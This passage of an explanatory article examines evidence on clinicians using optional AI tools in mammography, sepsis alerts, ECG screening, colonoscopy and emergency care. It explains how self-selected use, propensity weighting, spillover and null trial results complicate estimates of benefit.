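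Each clinician chose treatments for three cases without AI and then for six with it, all based on real hospital patients. Three of those six involved at least one prediction that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful. One group saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system replaced the potentially harmful ones with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so the system withheld every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. Real software would have to rely on the model's uncertainty instead and would do worse.

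The table shows the results for the conditions in which the AI's prediction was marked as potentially harmful.

| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments not given | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Wrong advice cost the clinicians 12 percentage points of accuracy. Withholding it brought unneeded treatments back to where they were without AI, but clinicians failed to give needed treatments as often as when they saw the wrong advice. The remaining 7-point gap in accuracy could be chance, while the increase in missed treatments is less likely to be. (The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may also have played a part.)

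A tool that gave no advice therefore had a different effect from having no tool. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the AI had found nothing, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when they saw the message. A simulation that assumed they would decide as they did without AI would have left out 11 additional untreated conditions for every 100 that needed treatment.

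The finding does not apply to Ames, who gets no message when she leaves her tool closed. It is more relevant to software that runs on every case but issues alerts for only some, because a clinician may take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

### Confident people and confident judgements

Wang, Wei and Xue (2024), in *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, studied whether self-confident people take less advice. They gave 120 medical students in China 20 exam questions about which medicine to prescribe. Students could choose one or two medicines, although only one was correct. They answered first alone and then again after seeing a recommendation and explanation from ChatGPT. The share of answers that included the correct medicine rose from 56 to 77 percent among students paid a flat amount, and rose less under two other payment schemes.

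Before the main task, the students answered ten practice questions and estimated how many they got right. Those with higher estimates were less likely to change their answers in line with the AI, even after Wang and colleagues adjusted for the students' actual scores. More able students and those further along in their training also changed their answers less.

Some of this probably reflects how the study counted advice-taking. Students whose first answer already matched the AI's had nothing to change, so they were recorded as not taking the advice, and abler students were likely to match more often. When the researchers counted agreement as following the AI, the links with ability, self-confidence and seniority all became small enough to be due to chance. Students also rarely resisted the advice. When a student's first answer did not include the AI's choice, the second did in about nine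 cases out of ten.

An experiment with members of the public suggests the opposite. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 US residents to estimate the chance that a person in a photograph was over 21. An AI then indicated whether the person was more likely to be over 21 or not, and participants could revise their estimates. They revised them most when the AI contradicted a confident judgement, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when the AI confirmed a confident one.

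Under standard probability theory, advice that triples the odds should move someone at 50 percent up 25 points, to 75, but someone at 5 percent up only about 9. The participants instead made larger shifts at the extremes, which suggests that they took a contradiction as a sign that their confidence was misplaced. The same pattern appeared whether the AI was right or wrong.

The two results are compatible, because a generally confident person may resist advice more than others do, but still change their mind more when it contradicts a firm judgement than when it resolves a doubt. Judging ages from photographs differs from clinical work, and a radiologist may hold firmer views about X-rays than most people hold about faces. But if clinicians behave similarly, unrequested advice can change their minds most, for better or worse, when they feel sure, and under selective use they never see that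 advice.

### Experience

The evidence on whether experienced clinicians benefit less is mixed. In the prostate study by Wu and colleagues, senior radiologists gained almost nothing from the AI, while general radiologists and urologists gained a lot. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Yu and colleagues, which found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would gain in the chest X-ray experiment. Martin finds a clear link between lower accuracy and larger gains only after accounting for calibration.

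Differences between the samples may explain part of the conflict. Wu and colleagues compared specialists with doctors from another field, whose unaided performance was much worse, so the AI could help them more. Everyone in the chest X-ray experiment was a professional radiologist, and differences in experience within one field may predict skill less well than differences between fields.

Less training may also make clinicians more responsive to any advice, good or bad. Jabbour and colleagues found that wrong AI predictions lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but by 10 among physicians. These figures cover mainly wrong predictions, so they don't show that the less-trained group would lose from AI overall. The same responsiveness could bring them larger gains when the AI is right.

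Experience with AI is distinct from experience in medicine. Clinicians who had used decision support before lost 9 points when they saw the wrong predictions and recovered all 9 when the system withheld them. Clinicians who had never used it lost 12 points and recovered only 3. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to show which of these differences explained the result. In the chest X-ray experiment, about 60 percent of the radiologists had used AI tools before, yet the average benefit was close to zero.

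### Should clinicians use AI only when unsure?

If AI helps clinicians when they are unsure and harms them when they are sure, then opening it only when unsure is the better policy on average across many clinicians and cases. It can still be the wrong policy for a particular clinician, because the effect of showing her AI when she is sure depends on how many of those cases she gets wrong.

In the 100-case example, each clinician is sure about 70 patients, and the AI is correct on 85 percent of them, with errors unrelated to hers. Suppose she consults the AI on all 70 and switches to its answer in a third of the cases where they disagree, without being able to tell good advice from bad.

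| In 70 sure cases | Right in 90% without AI | Right in 80% without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Her errors that the AI contradicts | 6.0 | 11.9 |
| Correct answers that the AI contradicts | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| Errors corrected if she gives in one time in three | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Correct answers lost if she gives in one time in three | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Net change in correct answers | −1.2 | +1.2 |

In these cases, overconfident clinicians are better off using the AI, but well-calibrated clinicians are better off without it. As in the earlier comparison, clinicians cannot tell from their own confidence which group they belong to.

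Even the well-calibrated clinician could gain if she were better at telling when the AI is right. If she changed her answer in half of the cases where the AI rightly contradicted her and a fifth of those where it wrongly did, she would correct about 3.0 errors and lose 1.9 correct answers. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment probably fell short of this, since they counted shared evidence twice. The losses in cases where clinicians were sure thus came partly from how people used the advice, and training might reduce them, though the experiment did not test this.

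Feeling unsure is not a reliable reason for a radiologist to consult the AI. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's were correlated, even among patients with the same correct answer. A faint or ambiguous image may therefore leave both unsure, and the AI's intermediate outputs were the ones that did harm. The radiologist cannot know that an output will be intermediate until she has seen it. Software could hide such outputs, but Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that telling her an output was hidden might lead her to miss more patients who need treatment.

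## Comparisons of cases read with and without the tool

Hospitals that introduce an optional tool rarely run an experiment. Instead, they have records of routine work, in which clinicians used the tool for some cases and not for others. PRAIM, the German mammography study by Eisemann and colleagues, is unusually informative about what goes wrong when researchers compare these two groups, because its software rated every examination, including those that radiologists read without it.

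### A free choice of viewer

PRAIM covers 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who were screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either found something suspicious, they discussed it with a senior colleague at a consensus conference, and if the suspicion persisted, the site recalled the woman for further tests.

The 119 radiologists could choose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and the two readers chose separately. At least one reader used it for 260,739 women. The other 201,079 women, for whom neither reader used it, formed the comparison group.

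During data collection, the researchers learned from feedback sessions that some radiologists used the AI viewer for examinations the software had tagged "normal" and switched away from it for the rest.

Their reasons for this were practical and had little to do with whether they wanted advice. The AI viewer could list the normal-tagged examinations in sequence for quick reading. But for much of the study it lacked synchronised zoom, which enlarges all four images at once and helps with suspicious findings. Annotations also transferred poorly between the two programs, and a consensus conference is easier when everyone has marked the images in the same program. A radiologist whose colleagues used the ordinary viewer therefore had a reason to use it too for any examination likely to go to a conference.

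The result was heavier use in easy cases, the opposite of Ames's habit. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this, called the resulting selection bias severe, and changed their analysis plan.

### What the switching did to the figures

The published counts show how uneven the use was.

| Software's rating | Examinations | Share read with AI support | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
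| Normal | 262,055 | 59.1% | 0.2 |
| Not normal | 199,763 | 53.0% | 14.2 |

Even a gap of six percentage points can distort the comparison, because nearly all the cancers are in the second row. Suppose the AI viewer made no difference, so that radiologists found cancers at the rates in the last column whichever viewer they used. The AI-supported group would still show 5.9 cancers per 1,000 women and the comparison group 6.7, which would make the AI look 13 percent worse. In a similar illustration by Eisemann and colleagues, usage rates of 61.7 and 66.8 percent create a false difference of 13.6 percent.

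In the 100-case example, using the tool for easy cases made it look better than it was, because the example counted correct diagnoses, which are more common in easy cases. In PRAIM, the same habit makes the AI look worse at finding cancer, because the study counted cancers found per 1,000 women, and the easy examinations contain almost none. The habit should make the AI look better on recalls, since radiologists seldom recall women whose mammograms look normal. If radiologists had used the AI viewer mainly when unsure, both errors would have been in the opposite direction.

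The next table gives the crude rates and the rates after adjustment.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI, crude | Without AI, crude | With AI, adjusted | Without AI, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Before adjustment, AI support was associated with 8 percent more cancers found and 16 percent more recalls, which a screening programme might consider a poor trade-off. After adjustment, it was associated with 17.6 percent more cancers found (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8) and 2.5 percent fewer recalls, though the difference in recalls could be due to chance.

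The switching explains the change in the detection figures but not in the recall figures. It should have made the crude recall rate with AI too low, but that rate was higher than the rate without AI, both among normal-tagged examinations (1.2 percent against 1.1) and among the rest (9.2 against 7.0). By a rough calculation from the published counts, correcting for the tag alone widens the gap in recalls from 16 to 28 percent. The reversal must therefore come mainly from the other adjustment, for who read the examination. Apparently the radiologists who used the AI viewer most worked in pairs, or at sites, that recalled many women anyway.

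The same calculation for cancers gives a gain of 23 percent after correcting for the tag, and adjusting for readers reduces it to 17.6 percent. PRAIM therefore involved selection of both cases and clinicians, and correcting for only one would have given a less accurate estimate for recalls than no correction.

### Propensity scores and overlap weighting

A propensity score is the estimated chance that a case would be handled with the tool, given its recorded characteristics. Eisemann and colleagues estimated it from which radiologists read each examination (547 combinations) and whether the software had tagged the examination normal.

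The researchers then used overlap weighting. Each examination counts in proportion to its chance of having been read the other way (without AI if it was read with AI, and vice versa), so untypical choices count most.

Suppose one pair of radiologists reads 10,000 examinations. The software tags 6,000 as normal, and none of those contains a cancer. The other 4,000 contain 60 cancers. The pair uses the AI viewer for 80 percent of the normal-tagged examinations and 20 percent of the others, and the AI has no effect on what they find.

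| | With AI, counted | Without AI, counted | With AI, weighted | Without AI, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 4,800 | 1,200 | 960 | 960 |
| Not tagged normal | 800 | 3,200 | 640 | 640 |
| Cancers | 12 | 48 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Cancers per 1,000 | 2.1 | 10.9 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The simple count makes a tool with no effect look very harmful. Weighting each examination by its chance of being read the other way corrects this. The 4,800 normal-tagged examinations read with AI each had a 20 percent chance of being read without it, so they count as 960. The 1,200 read without AI each had an 80 percent chance of being read with it, so they also count as 960. Weighting the other examinations in the same way gives both groups the same mix and removes the false difference.

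The weights also determine how much each pair's examinations count. A hundred examinations from a pair that uses the AI viewer half the time count as 25 in each group. They count as 9 if the pair uses it 90 percent of the time, and as about 1 at 99 percent. This is sensible because a pair that almost always uses the tool offers hardly any cases for comparison. But the 17.6 percent therefore mainly reflects radiologists who moved between the two viewers, and is weaker evidence of what would happen if a radiologist who never uses the AI started using it.

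Eisemann and colleagues chose the method by testing it and others on simulated data with the same switching and a known answer. Only this method recovered the answer without bias and with enough statistical power. They then applied several variations of it to the real data. Adjusting for each radiologist separately, instead of for the combination, gave a gain in detection of 19.0 percent. Adding the women's age, breast density and screening round, and whether a third radiologist had supervised, left the gain at 17.6 percent.

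They also ran a placebo analysis, which replaced the real choice of viewer with a fake one that could not have affected anything and left the rest of the model unchanged. Any differences produced by the model itself should appear here too. The average difference was 0.8 percent (interval −9.9 to 11.6), which the researchers take to mean that no confounding was left.

### What the adjustment cannot reach

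That conclusion seems too strong. The variations all adjust for recorded factors, and a fake choice built from recorded facts cannot reproduce an unrecorded reason for choosing. The most obvious possible reason is the radiologist's own suspicion. A radiologist might open an examination in the AI viewer, notice a faint shadow and switch to the other viewer for its zoom. They would then submit the report there, and the examination would count as read without AI unless the second reader used the AI viewer.

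Among examinations the AI tagged as normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 with AI support (20 cancers) and 0.23 without it (25 cancers). The tag may have led radiologists using the AI viewer to be less careful and miss some cancers. Or radiologists who saw something suspicious despite the tag may have switched to the viewer without AI, in which case the AI did no harm. The numbers of cancers are small, and the records fit both explanations.

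If radiologists did switch when they became suspicious, the true gain in detection is larger than 17.6 percent and the recall result is too favourable. The error could also be in the opposite direction, because the AI-supported examinations may have contained slightly more cancer to begin with. Among examinations without a normal tag, the software rated 3.7 percent as highly suspicious in the AI-supported group and 3.3 percent in the comparison group. The adjustment for readers may have removed some of this difference.

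Propensity score matching can leave substantial confounding, as a Japanese colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues illustrates. After matching, doctors had found invasive cancers in 1.8 percent of examinations without AI and 0.7 percent of those with it. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers' response to critics, points out that these cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, too large for the AI to have made much difference. The reply attributes the gap mainly to unmeasured confounding, but notes that the comparison is based on only 47 cancers.

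PRAIM does have some evidence that needs no comparison group. The software alerted radiologists only after they had judged an examination unsuspicious, so each changed assessment can be compared with the same radiologist's earlier one. Alerts appeared in 2,233 examinations and radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Without those 204, the AI-supported group would have had 5.7 cancers per 1,000 instead of 6.4. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may slightly overstate the benefit, since the second reader could have flagged some of them. The alerts alone could still account for a gain of up to 14 percent, which makes the adjusted gain of 17.6 percent more believable.

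Vara, which sells the software, funded the study and helped design it, interpret the data and write the paper. Three of the authors were Vara employees and held stock options. However, the researchers disclosed the switching in detail and published their data and code, so others can redo the weighting. The data do not include what the radiologists were thinking, and this cannot be added now.

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, avoids self-selection, but it tested a different arrangement in which software sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists. Its final results appeared in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). According to ecancer, screening caught 81 percent of cancers in the AI group and 74 percent in the control group, with false positive rates of 1.5 and 1.4 percent. Cancers found between screening rounds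 numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. MASAI supports the claim that AI can raise detection with few extra false positives, but it can't confirm the size of PRAIM's estimate, which was for a viewer that radiologists could choose whether to use.

### Sepsis alerts that someone confirmed

Two studies from 2022 made related comparisons, and people still cite both as evidence that the tools work. Each compared clinicians who acted on the software's output with clinicians who received it but did not act on it.

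The first comparison concerns TREWS, a Johns Hopkins University system that monitors patients' records and warns of sepsis. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, the study compared those whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours with the rest. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation, a relative difference of 18.7 percent. These figures imply death rates of roughly 14 percent with prompt confirmation and 18 percent without it. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a difference of 4.5 points for patients whom the system had also flagged as high risk, and notes that several authors had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells the technology.

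The patients without prompt confirmation include some whose clinician did not look at the alert in time and others whose clinician looked and disagreed. The comparison therefore cannot separate failure to consult the tool from failure to follow it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians eventually entered an evaluation for 89 percent of alerts, but for only 73 percent within three hours, and that they confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated.

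The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the alert from the circumstances in which clinicians responded to it. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that a late response may indicate an overstretched team. Patients of such a team may do worse with or without the software. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will also confirm an alert at once, and would have started treatment anyway. However, the most obvious cases may be the sickest, which would make prompt confirmation look less useful than it is. The researchers adjusted for what they could measure and described the result as an association.

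*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an article from October 2026, omits that caution and calls the study a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality". Better evidence on such alerts remains scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies, only three of which looked at what happened in practice. One of the three was a randomised trial in Thailand of a different system. In the alert group, 68 percent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60 percent under standard care. This comparison measures the effect of access to the alert on the speed of treatment, not on survival.

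### High and low adopters at the Mayo Clinic

The second study concerns software that screens electrocardiograms for a weak heartbeat, or "low ejection fraction". Mayo Clinic announced that clinicians described as "high adopters" of the tool were twice as likely as low adopters to diagnose the condition.

*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* describes how the software analysed every electrocardiogram automatically and how clinicians received weekly email reminders if no one acted on a positive result. These clinicians therefore did not choose when to consult the software, but they varied in whether they followed its recommendations. Cardiovascular Business defines a high adopter as a clinician who ordered an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, at least 64.3 percent of the times the software recommended one.

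This definition by itself produces part of the result, because doctors normally confirm a low ejection fraction with an echocardiogram. Suppose two doctors each receive 100 positive results, and 20 of each doctor's patients have the condition. If one orders the scan for 80 patients and the other for 40, without regard to who seems ill, the first will find about 16 cases and the second about 8. The first doctor finds twice as many cases because they scan twice as many patients, which would happen even if the software picked patients at random.

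The randomised trial behind the study measured the effect of giving clinicians access to the AI. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports that, in 120 primary care teams with 22,641 patients, doctors diagnosed the condition in 2.1 percent of patients with the AI and 1.6 percent without it. That is about a third more diagnoses, not twice as many. The adopter comparison may still indicate how many diagnoses clinicians miss by ignoring positive results, but only if high and low adopters had similar patients. The two groups of clinicians differed in at least one way, since high adopters tended to have less experience with medically complex patients.

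Researchers have since returned to randomising access. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, a 2025 trial among hospital inpatients, also found that automatic AI readings increased detection. In a later multicentre trial, clinicians saw the AI result only if they opened a link in the patient's record. BiotechHunter's copy of the registry entry, *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study of ECG-AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Software*, lists the trial as terminated, with 11,610 participants and an end date of May 2025.

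### Unaided colonoscopy after exposure to AI

All these comparisons assume that clinicians work on cases without the tool as they would if they had never had it. That would be false if using the tool on some cases changed how they worked on the others, an effect called spillover. The best-known evidence of spillover comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study at four Polish clinics of 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

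In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. It turned on or off automatically according to the date, so the doctors could not choose which patients to use it for. The researchers counted how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| Colonoscopies | Number | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
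| In the three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| In the three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| In the three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection with AI was about 3 points higher than detection without it in the later period, but about 3 points lower than detection in the earlier period. Either difference could be due to chance. If spillover caused the whole decline, introducing the AI lowered the clinics' overall detection rate from 28.4 to 24.0 percent, even though a comparison of AI days with other days would have shown a benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such a decline may have inflated the measured benefit in earlier randomised trials of colonoscopy AI. It could have done the same in PRAIM, where many radiologists worked with and without AI in the same months and the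 researchers had no earlier period for comparison.

The AI may not have caused the decline. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel would have helped to test both ideas, but the study has none.

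The clinics did extra colonoscopies because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and they used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The later patients may therefore have differed from the earlier ones, which may also have contributed to the decline. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the decline, but the reason for the examination was missing for 37 percent of patients.

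The decline also varied among doctors and clinics. Detection fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 male doctors. It fell most at the clinics with the highest rates beforehand, which is consistent with regression to the mean. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a milder interpretation, that doctors who can rely on the AI to spot growths turn their attention to other parts of the examination. They see this as dangerous only if nobody maintains the skill of spotting growths unaided, and recommend regular practice with the AI off. In a published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called their own work hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials.

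Later studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies without AI, then with it, then without it again, in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI and then fell to 36.3 percent, but after adjustment the first and last phases were almost the same. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

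The Norwegian result does not quite contradict the Polish one, because Pedersen and colleagues measured unaided work after the AI had been removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that a decline might fade once the tool is removed. Selective use is more like the Polish situation, because clinicians alternate between working with and without the tool. The doctors in the Japanese study also alternated, and their unaided detection held up over about three years. But doctors can improve through ordinary practice in that time, which could have hidden a loss.

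## Trials that offer the tool and leave its use to the clinician

Some researchers avoid the problem of unlike cases by measuring the effect of access. They decide who gets the tool and let those clinicians choose whether to use it. The drawback is that a null result (no clear difference between the groups) can have several causes.

The well-calibrated clinician from the 100-case example could produce one in at least three ways.

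| Reason for the null result | Unsure cases opened (of 30) | Sure cases opened (of 70) | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is no better than she is, with 60% right in unsure cases | 30 | 0 | 0 points |
| The AI is right in 85% of cases, but she seldom opens it | 2 | 0 | +0.5 points |
| The AI is right in 85% of cases, but she opens it mostly for the wrong ones | 10 | 50 | 0 points |

A hospital would need a better tool in the first situation and a quicker way to open it in the second. In the third, the clinician already uses the tool for 60 of every 100 patients, but she gains 2.5 correct diagnoses when she is unsure and loses 2.5 when she is sure, so there is no net benefit. A null result can also occur because clinicians open a good tool for the right patients but give its advice little weight.

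### An emergency department tool that doctors stopped opening

SHAKED is a decision support system built on several language models. *Nature Medicine* published a four-week evaluation of it in a busy emergency department in 2026. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. Length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations took 9.4 minutes less in the unit with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.077).

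Over the four weeks, use fell from 68 to 30 percent. The odds that a doctor would open the tool also fell by 28 percent with each hour of a shift. A doctor who opened it for 60 percent of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29 percent after four hours and 10 percent after eight. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations, equivalent to a rise from 40 to 67 percent.

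The researchers probably did not assign the tool at random. Yesil calls the study a trial but mentions no random assignment. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) describes a system called Shaked at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, Israel. Tundra Space's *Artificial Intelligence as a Decision Making Tool in Emergency Department*, a copy of a registry entry for what is probably the same system, lists the research there as observational. With only two units, random assignment would not have helped much, because other differences between them, such as staffing or how ill the patients were, would still be mixed up with the tool's effect.

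Even if the units were alike, the result would be hard to interpret because doctors didn't always use the tool. Suppose use averaged about half over the four weeks, and the tool shortened a patient's stay by 20 minutes whenever a doctor opened it. The average stay would then fall by only 10 minutes. If the units were of equal size and stays had a standard deviation of three hours (an assumed figure), chance could easily produce a difference of 20 minutes in either direction. For the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit, the tool would have had to save about an hour per use, or 100 minutes at the final usage rate of 30 percent. The P value of 0.99 for length of stay means the two figures were almost identical, but it doesn't rule out a useful saving when doctors opened the tool.

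The fall in use also made the study less informative as it went on. Because the required sample size varies with the inverse square of the usage rate, detecting a given benefit per use would require about five times as many patients at 30 percent usage as at 68 percent.

The developers reported much larger benefits. In July 2026, after six months of use, they told Ynetnews that the system had cut the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes and the time to admit patients by an hour. Judging by its P value, the four-week result for consultations is compatible with a wait anywhere from about 20 minutes shorter to one minute longer. The developers may have measured something slightly different. If they compared waits before and after the system arrived, their figures also include the effect of anything else the hospital changed.

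### Fatigue, workload and the threshold

Yesil attributes the falling use to doctors' fatigue, which plausibly explains the decline within a shift but not the decline over four weeks, unless doctors were also more tired at the end of the month than at the start. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which patients the tool was useful for.

Workload could also explain part of the decline within a shift. An emergency department may fill up during the day, and a doctor may be responsible for more patients in her eighth hour than in her first. More of her decisions may also concern people she has already assessed. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare doctors at the same hour of their shifts on busy and quiet days.

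In the threshold model, fatigue and workload raise *k*, the burden of consulting the tool, just as running late does. A doctor may therefore consult the AI about a patient she is 65 percent sure of in the morning, but not about one she is equally sure of in the evening. The usage log would look the same if she had skipped the tool because she felt surer about the second patient.

Tiredness may also make a clinician less accurate without making her feel less sure. She would then stop using the tool just as it became more useful to her.

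This pattern can make a useless tool look helpful. Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients early in her shifts and is right about 85 of them, and 100 late in her shifts and is right about 75. She opens the tool for 60 of the early patients and 10 of the late ones, regardless of difficulty, and it never changes her answer. She will be right in about 84 percent of cases with the tool and 78 percent without it, only because she mostly used it when she was fresher. If she also saved it for her hardest cases, as Ames does, the two errors would partly cancel out, but the records would not show by how much.

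Yesil attributes the higher use for radiology consultations to doctors saving the tool for complex decisions where it helped most. That would fit the threshold model, but consultation type only roughly indicates how unsure a doctor was.

### A chatbot that nearly everyone opened

Low use cannot explain the best-known null result in this field, which comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model.

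For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and suggested next steps. Graders scored these answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 74% |
| Physicians with usual resources and GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The estimated effect of access to GPT-4 on physicians' scores was 2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it (interval 2 to 30).

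All 22 physicians whose chat transcripts survived had used the chatbot at least once. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* (Siden, Kerman and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the transcripts, found that in each of four of the six cases, one or two physicians had not used it. At most eight of roughly 95 cases were therefore unaided, so the usage rate was above 90 percent. Correcting for dilution by the unaided cases raises the estimate from 2 points to only about 2.2.

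The physicians had therefore consulted the chatbot but gained little from it. GPT-4's score without them suggests that it could have helped them more, though probably by less than the 16-point gap implies. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds, and the scoring rewarded complete lists of evidence, which a language model can produce much faster than a physician working under time pressure.

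Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians might need training in how to write prompts. Other proposed explanations are that the physicians stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

Observations of clinicians make the last two more plausible. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians think aloud while solving complex written cases with a chatbot. The clinicians readily gave the chatbot plenty of detail, but then tended to skim its answer for one point that confirmed their view and move on. If Goh's physicians did the same, they would have had a high usage rate and almost the same scores as the control group. But twelve people are too few to show how common the habit is.

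A second trial of GPT-4, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, had a better result. In it, 92 physicians worked on five cases about managing patients rather than diagnosing them. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that access to GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and that physicians with access spent about two minutes longer on each case. Some of the gain may have come from the extra time. In the diagnostic trial, physicians with the chatbot had, if anything, worked slightly faster.

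Physicians used the chatbot less in the trial where it helped more. For each management case, two to five of the physicians with transcripts did not use it, or between 6 and 16 percent of cases overall. Physicians interviewed by Siden and colleagues also found GPT-4's answers to management questions too broad and relied more on their own experience. Neither the usage rate nor the physicians' opinion of the tool would have predicted which trial found a benefit.

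### Four ways of using the same chatbot

Physicians used GPT-4 in quite different ways, but a usage log counts every consultation the same. Siden and colleagues interviewed 22 physicians who had each worked through three cases with it, and grouped their prompts into four approaches.

| Approach | What the physician entered | Physicians who used it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-paster | The whole case | 15 |
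| Selective copy-paster | The parts that seemed relevant | 6 |
| Summariser | A summary in the physician's own words | 4 |
| Searcher | A short query, as in a search engine | 7 |

Nine of the 22 used more than one approach. Those who pasted in the whole case often wanted a broad list of ideas or wanted to save effort. One who summarised the case instead felt that pasting it in would be outsourcing the thinking. Searchers often had an answer in mind and needed only a fact or two to complete it. One typed in the answer they planned to give, to see whether the data supported it. Consulting the chatbot can therefore mean asking for a diagnosis when unsure or checking a detail when fairly sure, and an estimate of the effect of consulting it averages over both.

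Siden and colleagues expected physicians who entered more of the case to score higher. They compared scores across 253 cases from the two trials, and no approach did better than the others. But the physicians chose their own approaches, and Siden and colleagues warn that the choice probably depended on how hard the case was and how much the physician already knew. Suppose physicians pasted in the whole case when they would have scored 60 percent without the tool, and searched when they would have scored 80 percent without it. If they scored 82 percent either way, pasting would have added 22 points and searching 2, but the comparison would show no difference.

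The trials randomized access to the chatbot but not how physicians used it, so comparing results by type of use has the same case-selection bias as a comparison based on routine records. Comparing heavy users with the control group would have a similar problem, because nobody knows which control physicians would have been heavy users.

Goh and colleagues grouped physicians in both arms by how often they had used such chatbots before the trial, so the comparisons within each group were still randomised. Access raised scores by 5 points (interval −7 to 16) among physicians who had used them more than once a month, and lowered scores by 0.5 points among the rest. Only 21 physicians were in the more experienced group, so the difference could easily be chance. Prior experience is also not the same as use during the trial, when almost everyone given the chatbot used it.

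### When the software starts by itself

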